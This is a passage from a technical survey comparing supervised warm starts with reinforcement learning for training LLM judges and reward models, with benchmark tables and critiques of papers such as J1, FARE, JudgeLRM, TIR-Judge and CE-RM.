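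Chen and colleagues give a more general argument for why RL can still improve a judge trained on filtered traces. Suppose a judge can follow a reliable cue, such as whether an answer is correct, or a superficial one, such as whether it is longer. The judge can learn which cue to follow only from pairs on which the two conflict. If 80% of judgments succeed, and the cues conflict in 5% of successful judgments and 40% of failed ones, then they conflict in 12% of all judgments but only 5% of those that pass a filter for success. Filtering therefore removes many of the useful cases, while in RL the judge also produces the failures and receives low rewards for them. The argument assumes that the cues conflict more often in failures, which is plausible, but Chen and colleagues don't measure this in their own data.

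### A critic that hardly needed the warm start

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the clearest ablations of a warm start, though on a related task. The paper trains a critic to estimate, from a partial solution to a mathematics problem, how likely the model writing it is to solve the problem. The critic writes a reasoning trace and then a whole number from 0 to 10. It resembles a pointwise judge, but it predicts success instead of judging which answer is better.

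They started from Qwen3-8B-Base. For the warm start GPT-5 wrote traces for 12,800 partial solutions, and Shan and colleagues used them without filtering. In RL the critic's reward was 1 − (*r* − *v*)², where *v* is its estimate on a scale from 0 to 1 and *r* is 1 if the other model solved the problem and 0 if it didn't. They then measured the mean squared error of the estimates:

| | Without RL | With RL |
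|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 0.299 | 0.056 |
| SFT on GPT-5's traces | 0.137 | 0.051 |

RL alone achieved 98% of the total reduction in error. The critic's typical error, found by taking the square root, was about 24 percentage points without SFT and 23 with it. Shan and colleagues elsewhere report an error of 0.053 for their critic on problems from the same dataset, which suggests that a gap of 0.005 means little.

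GPT-5, the critic's teacher, had an error of 0.129. The critic nearly matched it after SFT and had a much lower error after RL. Shan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's weak result to its lack of information about the particular model it was assessing. RL gave the critic that information because every reward depended on whether that model actually solved the problem.

SFT mainly changed the length of the traces, keeping it within a narrow range. Without SFT, the traces started out longer and their length fluctuated throughout training. Shan and colleagues call the stage "beneficial but not strictly necessary". It took only about 0.3% of the computation in their whole pipeline, not counting the calls to GPT-5.

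Ablations on more distant tasks give mixed results for the warm start. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), a warm start made a search agent's training steadier but left it less accurate than RL from the original model. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) reports that, for a model that reasons about medical images, a warm start raised scores on tests close to the training data but lowered the average on unfamiliar ones from 28.94 to 25.05. But in *Illusion of Alignment* (2026), where a model had to detect hidden disagreement in conversations, RL alone barely improved on a baseline of 28.0%, while SFT alone reached 38.1% and the two together 51.8%.

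On the last of these tasks, RL received few informative rewards at first, so it needed SFT to get started. An instruction-tuned pairwise judge doesn't have this problem, which probably explains why the gains from SFT and RL overlap for judges but reinforce each other on that task.

### Judges trained without RL

If a supervised stage already provides much of the gain, a builder might leave out RL. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a family of judges called FARE without RL. They collected 2.5 million examples of five tasks, including pairwise comparison, scoring a single response and finding the first error in a worked solution.

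Xu and colleagues use iterative rejection sampling. The current model writes four judgments for each input in a large batch. The procedure keeps one randomly chosen correct judgment per input and discards inputs with no correct judgments. SFT on the kept judgments updates the model, which then judges the next batch. Xu and colleagues also remove the reasoning from a fixed share of the examples, 60% for the larger judge, so that those examples train only the verdict.

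| Judge | Training on judgments | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base after a short warm start | SFT, one round | 48.3 | 60.5 |
| FARE-8B, from that model | Repeated SFT | 55.7 | 63.8 |
| RM-R1-14B | RL-only | 46.9 | 64.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | None | 59.4 | 71.7 |
| FARE-20B, from that model | Repeated SFT | 64.3 | 74.4 |
| RM-R1-32B | RL-only | 54.3 | 65.9 |

FARE-20B also beat the much larger J1-70B, another RL-only judge, which scored 60.0 on JudgeBench. But FARE-20B's starting model, gpt-oss-20B, had already beaten both versions of RM-R1 without any training on judgments, so a large part of FARE-20B's lead comes from that model. Xu and colleagues present such results as a success for large-scale data over newer training methods, but each model's gain over its starting model is a fairer measure of the method. FARE-20B gained 4.9 points on JudgeBench and 2.7 on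 PPE Correctness, and FARE-8B gained 7.4 and 3.3.

The RM-Bench scores that the paper lists for two RM-R1 judges, 79.6 and 81.5, appear to be a copying error. They are Chen and colleagues' averages over three benchmarks, and the actual RM-Bench scores are 81.5 and 83.9. FARE-20B still leads with 90.5, but FARE-8B, at 79.2, is further behind RM-R1-14B than the listed scores indicate.

The gains from repeated SFT were largest on narrower tasks. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the faulty step in a mathematical solution, FARE-8B rose from 38.3 to 63.5 and FARE-20B from 73.9 to 84.4, close to GPT-5's 84.6. On When2Call, a benchmark about when a model should use a tool, FARE-8B rose from 59.7 to 80.3. Xu and colleagues had trained on preference pairs from the When2Call project, so that gain is weak evidence of improvement on unfamiliar tasks.

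FARE is stronger evidence against needing GRPO than against training a judge on its own outputs. As in RL, the model generates the judgments and a program checks their verdicts. But rejection sampling reinforces one correct judgment and ignores the wrong ones, whereas GRPO also makes the wrong ones less likely. Rejection sampling also keeps training on inputs where all four judgments are right, and GRPO would learn nothing from those. Because FARE and the RL judges differ in their starting models and data, these scores don't show whether GRPO on the same 2.5 million examples would have done better.

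FARE also worked as a reward. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with GRPO on questions with reference answers, using different programs and models to check whether each answer matched. With FARE-20B as the checker, the trained model averaged 45.2% on six reasoning benchmarks. In relative terms, this was 14.1% higher than with simple string matching (about 5.6 points) and 9.4% higher than with a model trained specifically for such checks.

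A builder who doesn't need written reasons has supervised options that take less compute. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar reward model to compare pairs of responses, using the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM. Its average score of 69.0 was only 0.9 points below the full DeepSeek-GRM judge, but its results were much less even. It beat DeepSeek-GRM on PPE Correctness (64.8 to 59.8) and fell far behind on RewardBench's safety category (52.3 to 88.0).

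*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier on top of Qwen3-1.7B, on 500 responses labeled by GPT-4o, at a cost of about $2.43. The study then used the probe as the reward in an RL run and compared it with a Qwen3-8B judge that writes out its judgments. The model trained with the probe scored 0.643 on science questions, against 0.594 for the model trained with the larger judge, and the probe needed 2.3 hours of judging time instead of 25. However, GPT-4o also graded the final models, which gave the model trained with the probe an advantage because the probe had learned to predict GPT-4o's labels.

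## Judges trained by reinforcement learning alone or before supervision

A builder can also skip the supervised stage and train the judge with RL alone. This saves the work of collecting written judgments, because GRPO needs only a label showing which response is better. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) chose GRPO for this reason when training the judge in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*.

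RL-only training may also produce better judgments. A warm start makes one way of judging much more likely than any other, so the judge may rarely try the alternatives during RL. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) reports this problem for an agent that searches code. SFT raised the agent's early performance but limited what RL could add, and applying RL directly to the original model gave the best results.

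A developer may also choose to teach a poor way of judging. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a judge that plans each evaluation before carrying it out. When the plan had to be a list of criteria, the judge scored 83.9 on RewardBench, about the same as the untrained model's 84.0. It scored 84.8 when the plan had to be a set of verification questions, and 86.8 when it could choose the form of the plan itself.

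### J1: reinforcement learning from an ordinary chat model

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using GRPO, without training on written judgments. They used their own set of 22,000 synthetic pairs, in which most rejected responses answer a distorted version of the user's instruction. For example, if a user asks for a vegetarian dinner for six, the rejected response might plan one for two. Both responses may be fluent and well organised, so the judge has to compare them with what the user asked.

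J1 needed little of the format and length control that a warm start provides. Rewarding correct formatting brought no noticeable improvement, and most of the pairwise judges' traces settled at around 500 tokens. Whitehouse and colleagues also observe that J1 learned to set out criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the responses. However, J1 is also prompted to give criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer. The prompt therefore explains part of this behaviour and partly substitutes for a warm start.

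### Rewarding a judge for being right in both orders

J1 trains on every pair of responses in both orders, with both versions in the same batch. In the main version of J1, each correct verdict earns a reward of 1, so a judge that always picks the first response would earn half the available reward. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a stricter reward that follows JudgeBench in counting a verdict only if it is right in both orders, so that always picking the first response would earn nothing.

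The 8B judges had these results on PPE Correctness, in percent:

| Judge | Right in one order | Right in both orders | Verdict flips, or scores tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untrained | 54.7 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Pairwise, each training pair in one random order | 58.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Pairwise, each training pair in both orders | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Pairwise, reward only if right in both orders | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
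| Pointwise | n/a | 53.8 | 9.4 |

Training on both orders barely changed how often the verdict flipped. The stricter reward reduced the flip rate by 8.1 points but lowered single-order accuracy by 0.8 points.

The pointwise judge in the last row learned from the same pairwise labels, which identify the better response but don't give either one a score. Whitehouse and colleagues split each pair, and the judge scores each response separately from 0 to 10, with one decimal place allowed. A program then compares the two scores and gives the judge a reward of 1 if the better response scored higher, and nothing for a tie or a reversed order. Scores of 9 and 1 would earn the same reward as 7.1 and 7.0, so training teaches the judge to rank responses, and its absolute scores may mean little.

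Most of the gap between the pointwise judge's 53.8% and the pairwise judge's 39.1% comes from how the scores are counted, because a pairwise judge has to be right in both orders and a pointwise judge only has to be right once. If each tie counts as half right, the pointwise judge scores 58.5%, slightly below the pairwise judge's 59.2% in a single order, so the pointwise judge's advantage on this benchmark is consistency.

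Averaging several scores for each response also breaks many ties. With 32 scores per response, the 70B pointwise judge reached 74.8% on PPE Correctness, compared with 73.7% for the pairwise judge with a majority vote over 32 verdicts.

### What J1's comparisons can show

Whitehouse and colleagues compare J1 with EvalPlanner, the judge that Saha and colleagues trained on the same pairs, and with Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1.

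| Judge | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.7 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 58.4 | 73.7 | 69.3 | 30.5 |
| EvalPlanner-8B | 53.0 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 |
| J1-8B | 59.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 65.7 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| R1-distilled Llama-70B | 71.1 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 46.0 |
| EvalPlanner-70B | 70.2 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
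| J1-70B | 72.9 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |

J1 clearly beats EvalPlanner at 8B. Its lead is smaller at 70B, and EvalPlanner is slightly ahead on RewardBench, even though Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to report. J1-70B's lead on JudgeBench is about 12 of the 350 pairs. Its 2.7-point lead on PPE Correctness is more reliable because that benchmark has about 12,700 pairs.

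Whitehouse and colleagues attribute J1's lead over EvalPlanner to online RL, in which the judge keeps learning from judgments it has just written. EvalPlanner instead learns from judgments collected before each round of training. For each pair of responses, the model writes five plans from the user's instruction alone and carries out each plan eight times, four times in each order. Saha and colleagues first run SFT on one correct judgment for each of 5,000 instructions, then DPO on correct and incorrect judgments for the same instructions. The resulting model writes new judgments of the remaining 17,000 or so pairs for a second round of DPO.

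EvalPlanner differs from J1 in both its warm start and the training method that follows, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these two differences. The results in Saha and colleagues' paper suggest that the warm start isn't what limits EvalPlanner's performance. In a smaller experiment with 2,500 mathematics instructions, SFT raised the RewardBench score from 84.0 to 86.8, and DPO then raised it to 90.5. SFT on verdicts without traces reached 86.2, so the traces added only 0.6 points before DPO.

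Fresh judgments seem to matter more. A second round of DPO raised the full judge from 92.3 to 93.9, whereas using all the pairs in a single round gave only 92.5. GRPO generates new judgments throughout training, which could explain much of J1's lead over EvalPlanner, whether or not a supervised stage came first.

The comparison with R1-distilled Llama is weaker evidence still. J1 scores higher on every benchmark, by 14 points on JudgeBench at 70B. Whitehouse and colleagues present this as a head-to-head test, but it compares a model trained to judge with one that wasn't, since DeepSeek's 800,000 examples taught general reasoning. J1 is good evidence that RL alone can turn an instruction-tuned Llama into a strong judge, but the paper doesn't show whether a warm start on judgments would have made the judge better, because they didn't train that version.

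### JudgeLRM: a supervised baseline that scores first

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, did compare SFT with RL directly, using the same starting models and training set. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the dataset from *JudgeLM* (2023), which has 100,000 examples with scores from GPT-4. The judge reads two responses and gives each a score from 1 to 10. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the judge agreed with the label:

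| Training | GPT-4 labels, 3B | GPT-4 labels, 7B | Human labels, 3B | Human labels, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 76.9 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| SFT | 83.6 | 82.0 | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| RL-only | 83.7 | 83.7 | 77.7 | 78.3 |

On labels from GPT-4, which also labeled the training data for both methods, RL led by only 0.1 points at 3B and 1.7 at 7B. On human labels from another dataset, PandaLM, it led by 7.1 and 4.7 points. RL also raised the 7B judge's consistency when the responses were swapped from 77.1% to 84.5%, although its reward did not take their order into account.

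The reward is more detailed than J1's. The judge earns 1 point for correct formatting and 2 for putting the two responses in the right order, but loses 1.5 for the wrong order. It earns another point for matching both of GPT-4's scores exactly, or 0.6 for coming close. It earns a further 0.2 if the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 gave scores of 8 and 6, a correctly formatted judgment with the same scores earns 4.2, one with 9 and 6 earns 3.8, and one with 6 and 8 earns −0.5.

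Correct judgments can earn different rewards, so GRPO has a training signal even when all eight judgments in a group are correct. Without the two rewards based on the size of the scores, the 7B judge's agreement with human labels fell from 78.3% to 75.8%.

Chen, Hu and colleagues also argue that SFT helps less where judging requires more reasoning. They sorted the PandaLM examples into five categories, such as office software and entertainment, and had GPT-4 rate how much reasoning each comparison needed. SFT raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 15.2 points in the office category, where 7% of comparisons needed reasoning, and by 5.6 points in entertainment, where 29% did. A straight line through the five categories explains 53% of the variation in gains (R² = 0.53), but with only five points, a fit at least this good would occur by chance about one time in six. RL's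 advantage over SFT grows with the share of comparisons that need reasoning, and a straight line fits that relationship much more closely (R² = 0.95).

A simpler explanation for both patterns is that the supervised judge gives its scores before its reasoning. *JudgeLM* trains its judge this way, and the supervised baseline in *JudgeLRM* appears to do the same. In one example, a user wants study notes on the history of the United States. The first response repeatedly calls the country's history "tumultuous", and the second is a list of dated events. The supervised judge scores both responses 5, then criticizes the repetition. The RL judge analyzes both responses before scoring them 2 and 9, and all three human annotators also preferred the second.

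A judge that scores first can't use its explanation to reach its verdict. The comparison by Chen, Hu and colleagues therefore mixes the effect of RL with the effect of reasoning before scoring, which should help most on judgments that require reasoning. Warm starts such as RM-R1's train the judge on reasoning traces that come before the verdict, and Chen, Hu and colleagues didn't test a warm start of this kind. Their results are a good reason to avoid score-first training data, but they are weak evidence about supervised stages in general.

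### TIR-Judge: checking responses with code

Some judgments need exact calculation, which language models often get wrong when they work in text alone. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge called TIR-Judge that can write and run Python code and read the result before deciding.

In one example from the TIR-Judge paper, a user asks for a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 Os. Untrained Qwen3-8B counted without running code and found 23 in response A and 20 in response B, yet it chose B, partly on the grounds that B had more. TIR-Judge wrote a short program that counted 58 in A and 60 in B and found lower-case letters in B, so it chose A.

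Access to code alone doesn't make a model a better judge. Qwen3-8B scored 65.5 on PPE Correctness as a pairwise judge without code and 65.7 with it. As a pointwise judge, its score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with code. Xu, Chen and colleagues then used RL to teach the model when and how to use code. A correct verdict gets a reward of 1 if the format is right and the code runs without errors in at most three calls. A correct verdict that breaks those rules gets 0.1, and a wrong verdict gets 0. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, the judge gets the full reward only if it doesn't use code.

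Xu, Chen and colleagues trained two versions from the same Qwen3 models. For TIR-Judge-Distill, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote judgments with code, and about 10,000 with correct verdicts served as a warm start before RL. TIR-Judge-Zero had no teacher for its judgments. Its training goes through a loop:

1. RL trains the original model directly.
2. The resulting judge writes four judgments for each prompt. A program keeps those with the right verdict, the right format and code that runs, and then picks one per prompt, preferring short judgments or those with few tool calls.
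3. SFT trains the original model on these judgments.
4. RL continues from that supervised model, and the process returns to step 2.

Only the first round uses RL alone. Before each later round, the judge is fine-tuned on judgments that it wrote itself after earlier RL. The name "Zero" therefore means that no stronger model wrote the judgments, although the judge did have supervised training. Xu, Chen and colleagues report further gains from repeating the loop. Rejection sampling and SFT without any RL brought only modest gains, so the RL rounds were essential.

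In this loop, SFT on the shortest successful judgments also discourages needless text and tool calls. Xu, Chen and colleagues credit this filter for the final judge's speed. It was faster than the text-only judges they compared it with, even though it had to run code.

### Unequal training time

The first two score columns below are for PPE Correctness. The other two are averages over the six benchmarks in the main comparison, which also cover instruction following and code.

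| Judge | PPE, Distill | PPE, Zero | Average, Distill | Average, Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, pairwise | 71.3 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
| 8B, pairwise | 73.0 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| 4B, pointwise | 65.9 | 69.8 | 67.8 | 69.6 |
| 8B, pointwise | 71.0 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 70.5 |

Zero does best on PPE Correctness with pairwise judging, where it leads by 5.0 points at 4B and 2.7 at 8B. Across all six benchmarks, it is ahead at 4B and slightly behind at 8B.

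The two versions also have different strengths. In pairwise judging at 8B, Zero was better at comparing mathematics answers in PPE (94.0 against 90.4). Distill was better on IFBench, which tests instruction following (74.3 against 68.9). At 4B, Distill scored 88.9 on RewardBench's safety category and Zero scored 78.2. These results fit the idea that a teacher helps most with skills the starting model lacks.

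Zero also had much more RL than Distill. For the 8B judge, the RL stage took 23.0 hours on eight H100 GPUs (184 GPU-hours) for Zero and 8.5 hours (68 GPU-hours) for Distill. With sampling and SFT included, the totals were 29 hours for Zero and 11 for Distill. Xu, Chen and colleagues estimate that Zero cost about $690 and Distill about $340, which includes $130 for Gemini's judgments.

The extra RL could account for some or all of Zero's lead on PPE Correctness. A fair test would give Distill the same number of RL rounds, but Xu, Chen and colleagues don't include one. At 8B, training with the teacher's judgments gave about the same average accuracy for half the money. Zero's results are still impressive for a method that needs no teacher, but they are weak evidence that a teacher's judgments do harm.

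*MLToolBench* (2026) shows that the result can change when the amount of RL is equal. It trained agents on machine-learning development tasks, with 100 RL updates whether or not SFT came first. With a reward based only on the outcome, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 29.6% of familiar kinds of task after RL alone and 39.2% after SFT and RL. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the rates were 41.2% and 48.0%. The agents with SFT still had more training in total, and long development tasks are quite different from choosing between two responses. Even so, this result conflicts with the one from *One Tool Is Enough*, so it is risky to settle the question for judges using results from agents.

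One of the JudgeBench comparisons in the TIR-Judge paper is misleading. Xu, Chen and colleagues list J1-8B's 42.0% beside TIR-Judge-Zero's 72.0%, but they tested TIR-Judge-Zero on each pair in one random order, while J1-8B's score counts a pair as correct only if the verdict is right in both orders. J1-8B was right on 63.1% of pairs in one order and 51.4% in the other, so the real gap is much smaller than 30 points.

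### Labels can carry a teacher's preferences

A judge trained without a teacher's judgments may still learn another model's preferences. JudgeLRM, for example, earned more reward for matching scores from GPT-4. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues trained a judge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is a similar case. It evaluates continuations of a text for quality and safety, and its verdicts serve as rewards during another model's pretraining.

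For the quality task, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to make the original continuations worse, which gave about 75,000 training examples. For safety, the same model judged each text eight times, and they kept only the texts on which all eight judgments agreed, leaving 3,192 examples. If the model consistently mistakes a type of harmless text for a dangerous one, its eight judgments will agree, the mistake will stay in the training data, and the smaller judge will learn it through RL.

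The judge's average reward on the safety task levelled off at 0.94 after about 100 steps. That figure measures agreement with the larger model's labels on texts that the larger model could classify easily. On the quality task, the judge was still improving when training ended at 500 steps. Before training, it had tended to prefer continuations that felt complete over those that fitted the text. RL helped to correct this without written examples of better reasoning.

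### When skipping the warm start is reasonable

The best candidate for RL-only training is a model that already reasons about responses and follows the required format. Qwen3-8B made format errors less than 1% of the time before TIR-Judge's training. A more demanding format can make a warm start necessary. J1's prompt allows free-form reasoning before a verdict, whereas Zeng and colleagues needed a warm start to make their search model reliably follow its three-step procedure. A builder can check a model by sampling a few hundred judgments before training and counting how many follow the format and have the right verdict. A judge meant to serve as a reward needs more checks, because accuracy on labelled pairs doesn't guarantee that another model can safely train against that judge.

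Another good reason is the lack of a suitable teacher. Xu, Chen and colleagues recommend distillation when the teacher is noticeably better than the student on held-out examples, and the Zero method when no better teacher exists or privacy concerns rule out sending data to one. The builder should test the teacher on the same kind of judging that the student will do. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash with access to code scored 78.0 on PPE Correctness as a pairwise judge, above both versions of TIR-Judge-8B, but only 67.1 as a pointwise judge, below both.

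A builder may also have a capable teacher but not want the judge to copy its habits. Filtering out wrong verdicts doesn't remove long-winded reasoning, needless tool calls or a fixed list of criteria that doesn't suit some questions. If the supervised data comes from the model's own judgments, as in TIR-Judge-Zero, the builder can select which habits to reinforce. As with RL, this only works for habits that already appear in some of those judgments. If the model never checks a calculation or considers a safety risk, a few judgments from a teacher or a person may be the easiest way to introduce the habit.

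## Preparing the supervised data and deciding when to stop

A warm start can be small. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Think-J*, used 707 written judgments to prepare a judge for RL, and Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, used about 2,200. RM-R1 had 8,700 and Xiaohongshu's search model had 150,000. With a small set, most of the work goes into choosing the examples, roughly in this order:

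1. Choose labelled pairs, and a teacher to judge them (or use the model itself).
2. Sample several judgments of each pair.
3. Discard judgments that contradict the label.
4. Balance what remains, so that the better response comes first as often as second.
5. Set aside some prompts for RL and others for comparing checkpoints.
6. Train, saving checkpoints along the way.
7. Choose the checkpoint from which RL will start.

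### Choosing the pairs and the teacher

Clean labels matter more than how the training pairs are selected. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on judgments of 1,000 pairs, varying where the pairs came from. With pairs from Chatbot Arena, whose labels are noisy, the model's RewardBench score fell from 68.8 to 68.3. With random pairs from Skywork's preference dataset, whose labels are carefully checked, it rose to 75.4. Choosing Skywork pairs that the untrained model had misjudged gave 76.1, and choosing those with the longest traces gave 74.2. Switching the source therefore changed the score by about 7 points, while the scores for the different selections of Skywork pairs were within 2 points of each other.

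To build their final set, Huang and colleagues ran the judge three times on each of 10,000 Skywork pairs and kept the 1,496 with at least one wrong verdict. Merging near-duplicate prompts left 870 pairs, and a final check for correctness left 707. SFT on DeepSeek-R1's judgments of these pairs raised Llama to 76.5, compared with 74.8 for SFT on correct judgments from the much larger HelpSteer2 dataset.

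The teacher's reasoning also matters. Huang and colleagues got a substantially worse judge when they took the traces from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, instead of DeepSeek-R1. A builder without a suitable teacher can train the model on its own filtered judgments, as TIR-Judge-Zero does.

### Traces or bare verdicts

A judge trained on bare verdicts can be accurate. After SFT alone, Xiaohongshu's model did much better when trained on labels than on traces, but after RL the trace-trained version did better. The main reason to include traces is that RL can then strengthen the criteria and comparisons that tend to lead to right verdicts. If a judge writes only "B", RL can change little except the probability of that letter.

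Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested this idea on mathematics, without training any judges. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning traces or only the final written solutions. They then ran RL under three difficult conditions: with only eight problems, wrong answer keys for 70% of the problems, or a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers.

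SFT on traces led to modest gains with eight problems and with majority voting, but not with wrong answer keys. SFT on solutions alone led to no real gain in any of the three conditions. When the team first trained the model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, traces produced large gains in all three, and solutions alone helped a little in one. The traces contained almost four times as many tokens as the solutions, so the extra text could explain part of their advantage.

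Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning supports the answer. Models with unfaithful reasoning reached high rewards quickly but improved less on new problems. With eight training problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's reward levelled off after 55 training steps, and its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 10.8 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Judges may well have the same problem, given the spurious correctness that Lai and colleagues found.

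The direct evidence on whether traces help judges is mixed. After SFT on HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B scored 54.6 on RewardBench with verdicts alone and 74.8 with traces, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.5 with verdicts alone and 79.8 with traces. The 79.8 is doubtful because another of Huang and colleagues' tables lists the same full set of category scores for a different training method. On another dataset, HH-RLHF, traces made no difference for Llama and added 2.7 points for Qwen.

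Traces can also be too long. DeepSeek-R1's judgments consist of a long reasoning process followed by a short explanation. Huang and colleagues suspected that one key factor settles most comparisons, so they kept only the explanation, which they call trace clipping. The table gives Llama's RewardBench scores after further training on HelpSteer2, either by online RL or by offline training (SFT combined with DPO).

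| Warm start | After online RL | After offline training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.1 |
| Full traces | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Clipped traces | 84.1 | 83.2 |

A warm start on full traces before online RL gave worse results than no warm start. This looks like the opposite of Rahman and colleagues' result, because a clipped trace resembles a final solution without the reasoning that led to it. One difference is that a short explanation of a preference still contains the deciding reason, while a polished mathematical solution may leave out the trial and error a model needs to learn. An 8B model may also copy the length of R1's reasoning without its accuracy, as Ren and colleagues observed in weaker models. Neither explanation has been tested directly, so a builder should try both lengths.

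Poor traces can do damage that RL doesn't repair. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about videos, scored 67.1 on the video benchmark MVBench, and RL alone raised this to 71.2. SFT on an existing collection of video reasoning traces lowered the score to 64.0, and subsequent RL raised it only to 64.3. On two other video benchmarks, the model also scored lower after SFT and RL than it did before either. The quality of the traces is the likely cause, but there was no run with better traces to confirm it.

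### How CE-RM checks judgments without human scores

CE-RM is a pointwise judge built from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It first writes a set of criteria from the prompt alone, then scores every response to that prompt against the same criteria, from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. In a preliminary test with a larger model, Qwen3-Max, using shared criteria beat writing new criteria for each response by 0.3 points on RewardBench, 1.0 on RewardBench 2 and 1.5 on RM-Bench. The advantage grew with the number of responses per prompt, which is two, four and six on these benchmarks, respectively.

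Preference labels contain no scores, so Hu, He and colleagues judged the quality of the teacher's evaluations by their consistency.

They started from Skywork's dataset of roughly 80,000 pairs and had the untrained 4B model score each pair several times. They kept about 29,000 pairs that it ranked correctly at most 60% of the time, then sampled about 12,000 with a balanced mix of tasks. For each prompt, Qwen3-Max wrote three sets of criteria. Under each set, it wrote three evaluations of the better response and three of the worse one, which makes 18 evaluations per pair. The team then applied three checks:

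- **The pair.** Under each set of criteria, all three scores for the better response had to be higher than all three for the worse one. That is nine comparisons per set and 27 in total, and a single failure removed the pair.
- **The criteria.** Of the three sets, the team kept the one whose scores varied least, and dropped the pair if even those scores varied too much.
- **The evaluation.** Of the three evaluations of a response, the team kept the one with the middle score.

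The second check chooses the set of criteria *i* that minimises

$$\text{Var}(s^{\text{better}}_{i1}, s^{\text{better}}_{i2}, s^{\text{better}}_{i3}) + \text{Var}(s^{\text{worse}}_{i1}, s^{\text{worse}}_{i2}, s^{\text{worse}}_{i3})$$

where each *s* is a score. Suppose one set of criteria leads to scores of 8, 8 and 8.5 for the better response and 5, 5 and 5.5 for the worse one. The two variances sum to 0.11. Another set leads to 7, 8.5 and 9.5 for the better response and 3, 5 and 6 for the worse one, with a sum of 2.61. Both sets rank the responses correctly every time, but the first leaves less room for interpretation, so the team would keep it. The middle evaluation of the better response would then be one with a score of 8.

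The first check is much stricter than checking a single verdict. A teacher that scored at random, without ties, would pass a single comparison half the time, but it would get all nine comparisons right under one set of criteria only 1 time in 20, and all 27 right only 1 time in 8,000. Lucky guesses are therefore rare in the supervised data. However, a teacher can pass the check and still score responses incorrectly. One that always rewards length will pass whenever the longer response is also the better one, and one that gives every response two points too many will pass every time.

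Hu, He and colleagues trained on the remaining examples, roughly 2,200, for three passes, or only about 100 updates at a batch size of 64. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and how much a response's score varied when the judge wrote new criteria each time.

| Judge | Accuracy | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 72.8 | 1.42 |
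| After the warm start | 76.5 | 0.89 |
| After RL | 81.1 | 0.44 |

The warm start added 3.7 points and RL another 4.6. When the final judge used criteria written by the warm-started judge, accuracy was 80.0. The warm start had therefore already taught the model to write fairly good criteria, and most of RL's gain came from better evaluations. The comparison has no RL-only judge, so it doesn't show how much of the final score depended on the warm start.

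### Reusing a pair without revealing its label

If the judge has learned a pair's verdict during SFT, it can repeat that verdict in RL without comparing the responses, and the pair then provides no training signal. The simplest way to prevent this is to use different prompts in the two stages, but strict filters leave few pairs to divide between them.

Hu, He and colleagues changed the supervised examples instead. Each example contains the prompt, the criteria and one of the two responses with its evaluation. The judge might learn that this response deserves an 8, but it doesn't see the other response or learn which one people preferred. In RL it has to score both, so the team could include the pairs behind the supervised examples among the about 5,700 pairs used in RL. For RL they required correct rankings under only one of the three sets of criteria, because RL doesn't train the judge to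 copy the teacher's text.

They also chose which response to keep so that the scores were spread as evenly as possible. If they had always kept the better response, the judge would have learned to give high scores to everything. Some information about the label still leaks, since a response with a 9.5 was probably the better one. A pairwise judgment can't be split this way because its trace compares both responses and ends with the verdict, so separate prompts are safer there.

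### Balancing the order of responses

For a pairwise judge, the builder has to check how often the better response comes first after filtering, because filtering can make a balanced dataset unbalanced. Suppose the better response comes first in half of 10,000 pairs, and the teacher is right 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. A filter that keeps only correct judgments then keeps 4,000 with the better response first and 3,000 with it second. The correct answer is "the first response" in 57% of the resulting training data, so SFT teaches the judge a milder version of the teacher's position bias.

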